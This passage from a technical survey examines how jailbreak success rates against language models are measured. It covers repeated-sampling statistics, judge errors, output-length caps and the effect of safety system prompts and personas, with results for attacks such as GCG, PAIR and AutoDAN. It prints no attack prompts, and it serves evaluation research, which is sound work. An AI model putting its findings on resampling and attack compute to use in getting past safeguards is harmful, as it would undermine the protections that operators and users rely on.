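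Plain sampling takes less computation than GCG. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG optimisation step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. Their full run of 250 steps therefore takes as much as about 23,000 answers, while plain sampling had already beaten GCG's single-answer success rate with 1,000. An attacker short of computing power might choose to resample, but one who can send only a few dozen queries to the target would do better with a GCG suffix prepared in advance, if it works on that target.

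## Repeated sampling: how success grows with attempts and whether it lasts

The best-of-K success rate can only rise as an attacker makes more attempts. How fast it rises depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Those differences also affect how often a prompt that has worked once will work again.

### The growth curve

If each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, the best-of-K rate is, as before, the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over the requests. Test sets with the same single-response rate can have very different curves:

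| Attempts (K) | p = 0.1 for every request | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe the spread of a quantity between 0 and 1. Its parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Under Beta(1, 9), most requests have a chance of success somewhat below 0.1 and some have a much higher one. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), 62% of requests have a chance below 1%, while a few succeed on most attempts. The easy requests succeed early, so further growth in the success rate soon depends on the hard ones.

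The Beta density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Multiplying it by $(1-p)^K$, the chance that all K attempts fail, just adds K to $\beta$. The average can therefore be written exactly, using the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions:

$$\text{best-of-}K = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}K^{-\alpha}$$

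For Beta(1, 9), the exact expression reduces to $K/(K+9)$. The approximation holds for large K, where the failure rate follows a power law, so ten times as many attempts multiply it by $10^{-\alpha}$. That factor is 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.79 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The failure rate falls more slowly when $\alpha$ is small because many requests then have almost no chance of succeeding on any given attempt.

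### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived this formula to avoid the cost of running thousands of attempts. (They describe a small $\alpha$ at one point as fast growth, which contradicts their own equations.) They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of successes on each request in a small trial, then extrapolate from the success rate in that trial:

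$$\text{best-of-}K \approx 1-(1-\text{best-of-}m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts in the trial. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000.

A simpler method estimates $p$ for each request as the fraction of trial attempts that succeeded, then computes $1-(1-p)^K$. If no attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of success is zero for any $K$. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

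Feng and colleagues compared the methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. A few of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge were easy to predict because nearly every request succeeded.

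The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, succeeded more often than random changes to the request's letters. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it. After 1,000, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the same judge.

The random changes come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which had already fitted curves to its results and found an approximate power law relating success to the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast success after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text models. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and some curves, such as GPT-4o's, bent in a way that suggested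 faster growth than a power law would predict.

### A model with temperature in it

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that success doesn't follow a fixed power law at all. The paper adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glasses, in which a system has to cross a barrier to escape. The chance that one answer to an altered request is harmful is

$$p=\min\left(1,\;e^{-a-h/T}\right)$$

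where $a$ is fixed for each request, $h$ is a barrier drawn at random for each altered version of it, and $T$ is the decoding temperature. With $a = 1.8$ and $h = 3$, the chance is 0.04% at temperature 0.5, 0.8% at temperature 1 and 2.2% at temperature 1.5.

Each request has an average chance of success across its altered versions, and the logarithms of these averages roughly follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured power-law exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. This rise alone doesn't rule out the Beta model, whose exponent also rises before it settles at $\alpha$.

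Prediction is a better test. Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 altered versions per request and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the trap model's predicted failure rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

These factors apply to the failure rate, which may already be tiny. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and beyond that the failure rate was below 0.1%. The choice of method would then change the predicted success rate by a fraction of a percentage point. It matters more for estimating how many requests will still fail when an attacker is very persistent.

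Other researchers have reported that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially instead of following the power law. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the failure rate depends on that request's chance of failing all $K$ attempts, $(1-p)^K$, which shrinks exponentially. The change came later in larger random subsets of the test set, as this explanation predicts.

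Biroli also tested the temperature term by using the values of $a$ fitted at temperature 1 to predict success on 100 requests at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a model that divides the whole barrier, $a$ included, by the temperature. But the formula only allows success to rise with temperature, so it can't describe an attack that works under greedy decoding and sometimes fails when the model samples. It also implies that success disappears as the temperature approaches 0, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that altered prompts remained effective there. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numerical representation of the request, which someone using a hosted model can't do, although the formula also fitted a smaller experiment with altered characters.

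### Spending computation on prompts or on answers

An attacker can use computation to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to it. Beyer and colleagues, in their work on sampling-aware attacks, measured this trade-off for five attacks on four open models. They saved the prompts each attack produced as it ran, sampled many answers to each at temperature 0.7, and compared different ways of using the same amount of computation. One optimisation step takes about as much computation as sampling 35 answers for PAIR and 322 for AutoDAN.

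Shifting computation towards sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. In some cases it matched the original attack's success rate with about a hundredth of the computation. The gain came from the number of answers rather than from random decoding itself. Single greedy answers succeeded 16.4% of the time and single sampled answers 14.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

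Beyer and colleagues tested whether optimisation improved the prompts by comparing the best-of-50 rate at each step with that of the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. AutoDAN had little room to improve on some models because its handwritten starting templates already worked well. Attacks such as PAIR, which runs for 20 rounds, collect a new answer every round, so part of the apparent benefit of rewriting the prompt may come from having more answers.

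Even GCG mainly reduced refusals. The judge's scores fell into clusters that roughly matched refusals, compliant but irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. On most models, compliant answers did not become more likely to be harmful as GCG ran.

Extra samples also changed comparisons between models and between attacks. GCG had a lower success rate on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per request (25% vs. 32%), but a higher one with 50 (73% vs. 65%). Beyer and colleagues also tried a version of GCG that makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible, instead of pushing the model towards a compliant opening. On Gemma, this variant's success rate rose from 6% with one answer to 79% with 50, while ordinary GCG's rose from 20% to 87%.

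### Whether a successful prompt works again

Finding one harmful answer doesn't mean that the prompt will reliably produce another. If prompts differ in their chance $p$, those that have just succeeded tend to have higher chances than the rest. Among prompts selected by one random success, the expected chance of a second is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p^2}{\text{average of } p}$$

For the three distributions in the table above, this gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.55. The more unevenly the chances are distributed, the more we can infer from one success about the next attempt.

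Hughes and colleagues tested this directly. They took altered prompts that had already produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times at temperatures 0 and 1. The table shows the average share of harmful answers for six models from 2024:

| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
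| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |

When Hughes and colleagues resent a prompt that had worked once, it usually failed. Averaged across models, it worked again 28.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0. (The paper's caption gives 32% and 47%, which don't match its own figures.)

Average success was similar across temperatures, but at temperature 0 most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The all-of-k success rate measures this kind of reliability by counting a prompt as a success only if all k trials succeed. With independent trials, it is the average of $p^k$ across prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's chance of success in one trial. The all-of-5 rate is 33% if a third of prompts always work and the others never do, but only 0.2% if every prompt works 28.6% of the time.

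The best-of-K rate measures the danger from someone who can keep trying and needs only one harmful answer. The all-of-k rate is more relevant to a prompt that someone publishes for others to use, and *The Great Pretender* uses this stricter criterion. The two rates can rank the same results in opposite orders. In the growth-curve example, the Beta(0.1, 0.9) test set has the lowest best-of-K rates but the highest all-of-5 rate, at 2.4%, compared with 0.05% for Beta(1, 9) and 0.001% when every request has the same chance of success.

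Researchers can estimate both rates from the same stored answers. If $c$ of $M$ answers to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection contains at least one harmful answer, or only harmful ones, is

$$\text{best-of-}K = 1-\frac{\binom{M-c}{K}}{\binom{M}{K}}\qquad\qquad \text{all-of-}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}$$

If 30 of 100 answers to a request are harmful, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (the best-of-5 rate) is 84%, and the chance that all five succeed (the all-of-5 rate) is 0.2%. Averaging each rate over all requests gives the rate for the test set. The calculation can't cover more attempts than the number of answers collected, and it relies on correct labels and independent attempts.

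### How judge errors accumulate

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has little effect on a single-response success rate. But over 50 answers, a request that never gets a harmful answer has a 39% chance of counting as a success ($1-0.99^{50}$), if the errors are independent. Missed harmful answers lower the all-of-k rate. If the judge misses 5% of them, a request that always works will pass a ten-trial test only 60% of the time.

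*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to score the same stored answers from Gemma 2 9B, which ran behind a defence that paraphrases requests. GPT-5 mini classified 1.9% of individual answers as harmful, while WildGuard, a safety classifier, classified 18.2% as harmful. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 41% with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 99% with WildGuard. The paper attributes much of WildGuard's higher rates to answers that repeat a harmful request without carrying it out.

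Biroli's results show that a very high success rate can depend heavily on the judge. With 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests, the main judge labelled at least one answer to every request as harmful. When a second judge also had to agree, 39 requests never succeeded, which lowers the rate from 100% to about 90%. In a hand-labelled sample, only 14% of the main judge's positives were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. The trap model still predicted better than the Beta model with the HarmBench judge's labels, so the dispute over the shape of the curve, unlike the absolute success rates, doesn't rest on the weaker judge alone.

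False positives matter less when the judge marks many answers to a request as harmful, since at least one is likely to be a true positive. Beyer and colleagues had people check answers that their judge had marked as harmful. The judge was right on 59% of the greedy answers and 54% of the answers that were the only positive among many samples. Correcting for such errors lowered their estimate of GCG's best-of-50 success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62%, and of its single-response rate from 32% to 25%. However, if only 59% of the single-response positives were real, that rate would be about 19%.

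Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand and automatically rejected very short answers and those that mostly repeated the request. This removed false successes but could also make the final rate too low. Their search stopped as soon as the classifier reported a success, so a false positive could end it before the attack actually succeeded.

### When 100 attempts are really one

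Repeated attempts add information only if something varies between them, and almost nothing varies when the same prompt is sent at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues found that sending unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0 barely increased success. Their full attack adds variation by altering the prompt. Switching it from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered its success rate on text models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

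Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own first run. One of their attacks uses a fixed template to rewrite each request as a code-completion task, so all 100 attempts on a request used the same prompt. The target model also ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The 100 attempts were therefore effectively one attempt repeated, with slight differences caused by how the server batched requests. The error affected six of the 18 experimental conditions in that round, and Zhang and colleagues reran the whole set at temperature 1.

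Each stored answer was genuine, so reading them individually would not have exposed the mistake. The single-response rates were still valid for temperature 0, but the best-of-100 rates didn't measure how often an attacker would succeed with 100 different attempts. The same mistake can make an all-of-k rate too high, because every copy of a successful answer also counts as a success.

Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number of attempts and reporting the median. In their corrected main experiments, this figure was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is worth investigating but doesn't prove an error, since a defence that blocks requests with a standard refusal also produces many identical answers.

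## Output length: how much of the answer is generated and judged

Evaluations usually limit how many tokens the model generates, and some also limit how much of the output the judge reads. The judge may therefore score only part of the answer the model would have given, so either limit can change the attack success rate even when the model, the attack and the decoding rule stay the same.

### Three lengths

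Suppose a model needs 700 tokens to answer a request in full, but the software stops it at an output cap of 512 tokens and the judge reads only the first 300. The evaluator chose the cap and how much the judge reads, but the length of the full answer depends on the model, the request and the attack. With a cap of 1,000, the model would end its turn at 700 tokens, and raising the cap further would make no difference.

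Some attacks lead to long answers. DeepInception, one of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, asks for a story nested several layers deep, and a small cap could end it before the last layer. The prompt and answer together can also fill the context window, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 2,048 tokens for Llama 2 and Vicuna.

*Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025) found that the relationship between total output length and safety score varied by attack, so there is no simple way to correct a success rate for length.

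### A change of up to 30%

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) varied the number of tokens that the target model generated and scored the answers by phrase matching, which looks only for stock refusals. The choice of length changed attack success rates by up to 30%, which is a maximum rather than a typical effect. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so part of the gap between their published rates could come from this setting. HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens so that the metric would stabilize.

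A hypothetical set of 100 answers shows how length can have this effect. In this example, any answer that starts to comply and then retracts does so before giving any harmful detail.

| Type of answer | Number | Phrase matching, opening only | Phrase matching, full answer | Content judge, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses throughout | 60 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Complies throughout | 15 | Success | Success | Success |
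| Starts to comply, then retracts | 10 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Starts by refusing, then complies | 15 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **25%** | **15%** | **30%** |

The 25% from the openings is closer to the content judge's 30% than the 15% from the full answers, but only because the matching errors happen to partly cancel out. Phrase matching disagrees with the content judge on 25 of the 100 answers when it uses the openings, but on only 15 when it uses the full answers, and those 15 errors are all in the same direction.

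Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding, under which a 50-token answer is the start of the 512-token answer to the same prompt. Extending the answer can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. So if the judge searches the whole answer, raising the token cap can only lower the success rate measured by phrase matching or leave it unchanged. Some of that drop may be spurious, since a complete phishing email might well include the words "I apologize".

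A short cap on output length particularly favors attacks optimised to produce a compliant opening, such as GCG. If the judge is given only the opening, the score shows little more than whether the optimisation reached its target. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can produce the whole target sequence and still "recover" with a safe answer.

A short cap tends to lower measured success when the judge looks for harmful content. HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or very short examples, and they require actual code when the request is for a program. An answer cut off during its introduction will therefore usually count as a failure, even if the model was about to comply. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, and for these a separate program checks for passages that match the original. It can't find a match until the model has reproduced enough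 of the text.

Once nearly every answer ends before the cap, raising the cap further barely changes the measured success rate under either kind of judge, but that rate may still be wrong. In the example, phrase matching levels off at 15% and misses half of the harmful answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also replaced phrase matching with a trained classifier, which they describe as less sensitive to output length.

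On answers that start with a refusal and then carry out the request, phrase matching was right 45.2% of the time, GPT-4 with PAIR's judging instructions 89.0%, and the new classifier 95.7%. The researchers had prompted an uncensored model to write these answers, so the test doesn't show how often real attacks produce them. On a set of answers from the benchmark's own attacks, phrase matching matched the human labels 69.9% of the time and the classifier 93.2%.

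### Where to stop

Two years after HarmBench set its standard, Beyer and colleagues still found no consistent rule in the literature. Some researchers fix the number of tokens the target model generates, while others fix the number given to the judge. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the full answer, up to the token that ends the model's turn.

Giving every target model the same fixed token cap limits compute and is easy to reproduce, but some models can fit more of an answer within the cap than others. A model that starts with three paragraphs of background may reach the cap before the harmful part, when a terser model would already have finished. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 512 tokens from one may contain more words than 512 from another.

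Judging the full answer comes closest to ordinary use, where people can usually read a reply to the end, but some answers never end. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tested models on harmful requests they had rewritten with jailbreak techniques. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached the output cap in 22.9% of trials. They attribute this to endless runs of stacked accent marks, which a higher cap would only have made longer. An evaluation of full answers therefore still needs an output cap and a rule for scoring the answers that reach it.

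Fixing the length of the judge's input controls how much text is judged, but harmful content may come after the cut. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives an example with prompts rather than answers. The experiment placed harmful passages at the beginning, middle or end of long harmless texts, which were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the safety classifiers. The classifiers therefore received only harmless material from 200 of the 300 texts, and the paper now presents the results as a test of whether they detect the harmless wrapper.

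A fixed input would also help if judges are less accurate on longer or shorter texts, but the evidence for this is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the quality of 500 ordinary answers from 1 to 10, then rate longer versions that contained no new information. The average rating rose by 0.18 points with Llama 2 as the judge and 0.21 with Vicuna, and fell by 0.28 with Qwen3. These changes were small, and the task was not to detect harm.

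Beyer and colleagues compared two common safety judges on about 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Differences in answer length could contribute to these biases, but so could differences in style or subject.

### When reasoning uses up the allowance

Output caps matter more for reasoning models, because the reasoning comes first and usually counts towards the cap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by reinforcement learning, describes the usual mistake, in which an evaluator copies a cap from a test of non-reasoning models, the reasoning model reaches it before finishing its reasoning, and the missing answer scores zero.

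In capability tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the output cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the results on 197 of 512 items and made none worse. In a separate comparison, caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens gave the same answer to 99.47% of 1,319 questions. Other setups may not show the same plateau, and the book recommends testing caps separately whenever a model writes out its reasoning.

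How high the output cap must be depends on the model and the task. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) measured reasoning lengths on multiple-choice tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a median of 195 tokens on medical exam questions and 852 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen3.7 Plus used a median of 3,401 on the same questions. It gave a valid answer within 1,500 tokens in only 19% of cases, compared with 59% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A shared cap of 1,500 would distort a comparison between the two.

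Long prompts can make the problem worse. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which tested models that answer from supplied documents, reports that 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%) came back empty. It attributes such failures to long or noisy prompts that lead to longer reasoning. When the researchers reran one set of questions with an allowance of 4,096 tokens and a single retry at 8,192, they still lost 1.8% to 5.4% of the answers, depending on the condition. Many jailbreaks also make the prompt longer or more confusing, so they could use up more of the allowance than the plain requests they are compared with.

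A cap of 512 tokens is too small for some safety tests. *RAPO* (2026), which trains models to reason more carefully about risks, reports an average of 743 reasoning tokens on one set of attacked requests, not counting the answer.

In a capability test, a missing answer makes the model look worse. In a jailbreak test, it can make the model look safer or less safe, depending on how the evaluator scores it. Suppose an attack would get harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests if the model could always finish, but the cap ends 25 runs before an answer appears. The measured success rate depends on the scoring rule and on how many of the 25 lost answers would have been harmful:

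| Treatment of missing answers | 10 of the 25 would have been harmful | 20 of the 25 would have been harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 20% |
| Leave out | 40% | 27% |
| Count as successes | 55% | 45% |

Phrase matching does what the last row describes, counting an empty answer as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. Leaving out the missing answers gives the right rate only if they would have been harmful as often as the rest.

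Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that cut-off trials differ from completed ones. They ran 40 trials per item on each of nine models and recorded which trials reached the cap. In the harmful-request test, the share that reached it ranged from 0.9% to 22.9% across models, and was 14.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. For all nine models, the judge rated cut-off trials as safe less often than completed ones, by between 8 and 44 percentage points. This is probably because refusals are short, while detailed harmful answers are more likely to reach the cap. The cut-off trials often contained enough text for the judge to find harmful content, so not all of them were cut off before the model began its answer.

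To estimate the effect on a model's score, Wang and colleagues multiplied the share of trials that reached the cap, $r$, by the difference in safe rates, $\Delta$. The product relates two averages:

$$p_{\text{all}} = p_{\text{completed}} + r\,\Delta$$

Here $p_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all trials that the judge rated safe, and $p_{\text{completed}}$ is the share of completed trials rated safe. The product was below 4 percentage points in 35 of 36 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that produced endless accent marks, on harmful requests.

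The product measures how much the score would change if Wang and colleagues left out the cut-off trials. They treat it as an upper limit on the error from truncation, but letting those trials finish could change the score more. Qwen3-8B reached the cap in 11.8% of trials and had a product of 3.8 points. If truncation had reversed the verdict on most of those trials, always in the same direction, the error could be close to 12 points.

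The most extreme truncation in Wang and colleagues' work occurred in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's false claims. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially reached the token cap in 95.7% of trials, which fell to 8.1% with a cap of 24,287 tokens. For Falcon-H1R-7B, another reasoning model, a rerun reduced the share from 81% to 1.9%. Wang and colleagues also raised the caps for these two models in other tests, but on harmful requests the models still reached them in 11.6% and 13.8% of trials. An unsuitable cap can therefore badly damage a test of a reasoning model, but the sycophancy results don't measure how much it would change a jailbreak's success rate.

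For reasoning models, evaluators must also choose which part of the output to judge. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels only the final answer as a refusal or compliance. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, rates 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the final answers as unsafe. The two rates are almost equal, but an unsafe trace doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer. Both rates exclude outputs that lack a trace or a final answer.

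When a run reaches the cap before the answer, the right verdict depends on what the user can see. The user gets nothing harmful if the application hides the reasoning, but if the reasoning is visible, it may already contain harmful details that a judge given only final answers will miss.

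## System prompts: safety instructions, empty prompts and ordinary roles

The operator of a chat model can use the system prompt to set safety rules or give the model an ordinary role, or can leave it out. An online shop, for example, might tell its model never to help with anything illegal, tell it to act as a cheerful sales assistant, or send it the customer's question alone. Safety rules usually lower attack success, though far more on some models than on others. Ordinary roles can raise or lower it substantially, even though they aren't written with safety in mind.

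### The prompt that Meta withdrew

Much of the evidence comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 with a default system prompt. The prompt asked for helpful, respectful and honest answers and ruled out harmful, toxic or illegal content. Because it also caused false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request, Meta stopped using it by default in August 2023 but kept it as an option. Someone who tested "Llama 2 with default settings" in July and again in September could measure two different success rates on the same weights.

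Later papers differed in how they handled the system prompt. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) lists the settings used in nine published attacks. Three of the attack papers, including GCG's, used a system prompt with safety rules. AutoDAN's didn't, and practice in the other five, including PAIR's, was mixed. Some researchers removed the original prompts so that all models were tested under the same conditions. This removed more safety instructions from Llama 2 than from Vicuna, whose prompt only asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers.

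"No system prompt" is ambiguous, because some chat templates add a default prompt when the conversation contains none. Qwen2.5's template adds a line that names the model and calls it a helpful assistant, but only if the system message is missing. If the system message is present but empty, the template leaves that line out. Llama 3.1's template always adds a system message with the training data's cutoff date and the current date.

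### How much safety rules lower the rate

Xu and colleagues ran AutoDAN and PAIR against five open models from 2023 and 2024. They compared an empty system prompt with a safety prompt, which they made by adding a reminder to behave responsibly to Llama 2's old default:

| Target model | AutoDAN, empty prompt | AutoDAN, safety prompt | PAIR, empty prompt | PAIR, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
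| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 88% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 82% | 88% | 60% |

The safety prompt lowered all ten rates, by 8 to 36 percentage points. An 8-point drop removed every PAIR success on Llama 3 but fewer than a tenth of AutoDAN's successes on Mistral. The prompt also hid a difference between models. Llama 2 looked twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 with an empty prompt, and both scored zero with the safety prompt. (What appears to be the same empty-prompt condition occurs in another of the paper's experiments, with rates up to four points different, so small gaps in the table mean little.)

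A more dramatic contrast comes from Zou, Chen and Li (2024), in *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* They used an automated tool to find 300 successful jailbreak prompts for each model under each of three conditions. The first had no system message, the second a single sentence calling the model a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and the third a long message with most of Llama 2's default safety rules. They then tried each set of prompts under the other two conditions. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the success rates were:

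| Message used to find the prompts | Tested with no message | Tested with short message | Tested with long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| Short | 57.7% | 100% | 13.7% |
| Long | 36.3% | 34.3% | 100% |

Prompts that always worked without a system message worked only 7% of the time with the long one. But the three 100% figures hold by construction. Zou and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded, so changing the message could only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. When they removed the safety rules, prompts that had succeeded with the long message worked only 36.3% of the time. When they replaced the empty message with the single word "None", which contains no safety rule, prompts found without a message worked only 46.0% of the time. If the target model sampled its answers, some of the original successes may also have been due to chance and would have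 failed on a second try.

The middle row gives a fairer comparison because its prompts came from neither of the two conditions being tested. In that row, the long message lowered success from 57.7% to 13.7%. In the same comparison, success fell from 81% to 38% on GPT-3.5 and from 89% to 57% on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, but it didn't fall on Vicuna 13B (96% without a message, 97% with the long one). The long message was both longer and stricter than the short one, so the experiment can't show whether length alone helps.

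A system message without safety rules had no consistent effect. On Llama 2 13B, prompts that had jailbroken the model with the long message in place succeeded 67.7% of the time with no message and 97.0% with the one-sentence message about a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. On Llama 2 7B, adding the one-sentence message made almost no difference.

Zou and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that rewrote the long message for 30 rounds and kept the versions with the lowest attack success. They tested the results on 700 jailbreak prompts that the search hadn't used. Three succeeded against the best message for Llama 2 7B, and 290 against the best message for Vicuna 13B. The search scored messages only on attack success, so it wouldn't have penalized one that also made the model refuse harmless questions. Meta dropped its own prompt because it caused such refusals.

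### The same rules on two model families

Llama 2 may resist attacks better with its default prompt because of the prompt's content, or because of how Meta trained the model to treat system prompts. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the two explanations.

Their main experiments concern a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. For each of 13 open chat models, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Erasing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues then edited the weights so that the models could no longer produce this direction. They sent 159 HarmBench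 requests to the edited models under greedy decoding, with and without each model's default system prompt:

| Edited model | With default prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of Llama 2's safety rules can't explain the whole gap between Llama 2 and Qwen, whose default prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, success fell from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model, far less than on Llama 2.

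Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited 7B models under 12 system prompt conditions: no prompt, an empty prompt, and ten prompts that mentioned safety or ethics. Success averaged 30.0% on Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). If Llama 2 again scored 79.9% without a prompt, it averaged about 25% across the other 11 conditions. They suggest that Llama 2 may follow system-level instructions more closely than other model families, but say a more systematic study would have to confirm this.

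System prompts can still affect jailbreak success on Qwen. Xu and colleagues' safety prompt cut AutoDAN's success on Qwen1.5 7B by 28 points. They used a prompt-based attack on a later version of Qwen than Arditi and colleagues tested, and its refusal mechanism was intact. Arditi and colleagues had already removed most of their model's ability to refuse, so safety rules may have had little left to strengthen. Their experiment shows that a prompt's effect depends on the model, but it doesn't measure how well the prompt would protect an unmodified Qwen or Llama model from a jailbreak prompt.

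### Personalities and everyday roles

Park and colleagues, whose temperature results appeared earlier, also tested system prompts unrelated to safety. Each of their five prompts describes a person who is high in one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The conscientious prompt, for example, describes an organised, self-disciplined and cautious person who takes pride in their work.

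The researchers ran PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN on seven open models in the default state and saved the resulting attack prompts. They then sent these prompts to each model at temperature 0, both in the default state and with each personality. The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, so each request changes the success rate by two percentage points. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Without an attack, no request succeeded in any state.

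Some of the 21 combinations of attack and model changed enormously, while others hardly moved:

| Attack and target model | Default state | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| LAA, Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| LAA, Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| LAA, Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 16% | 16% | 18% |
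| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 36% | 26% | 40% |

The rise from 2% to 58% means a change from one request to 29, which is much too large to be chance. If refusal is only slightly more likely than a harmful answer, as in the two-token example, a personality that makes it slightly less likely would turn many refusals into harmful answers at once under greedy decoding.

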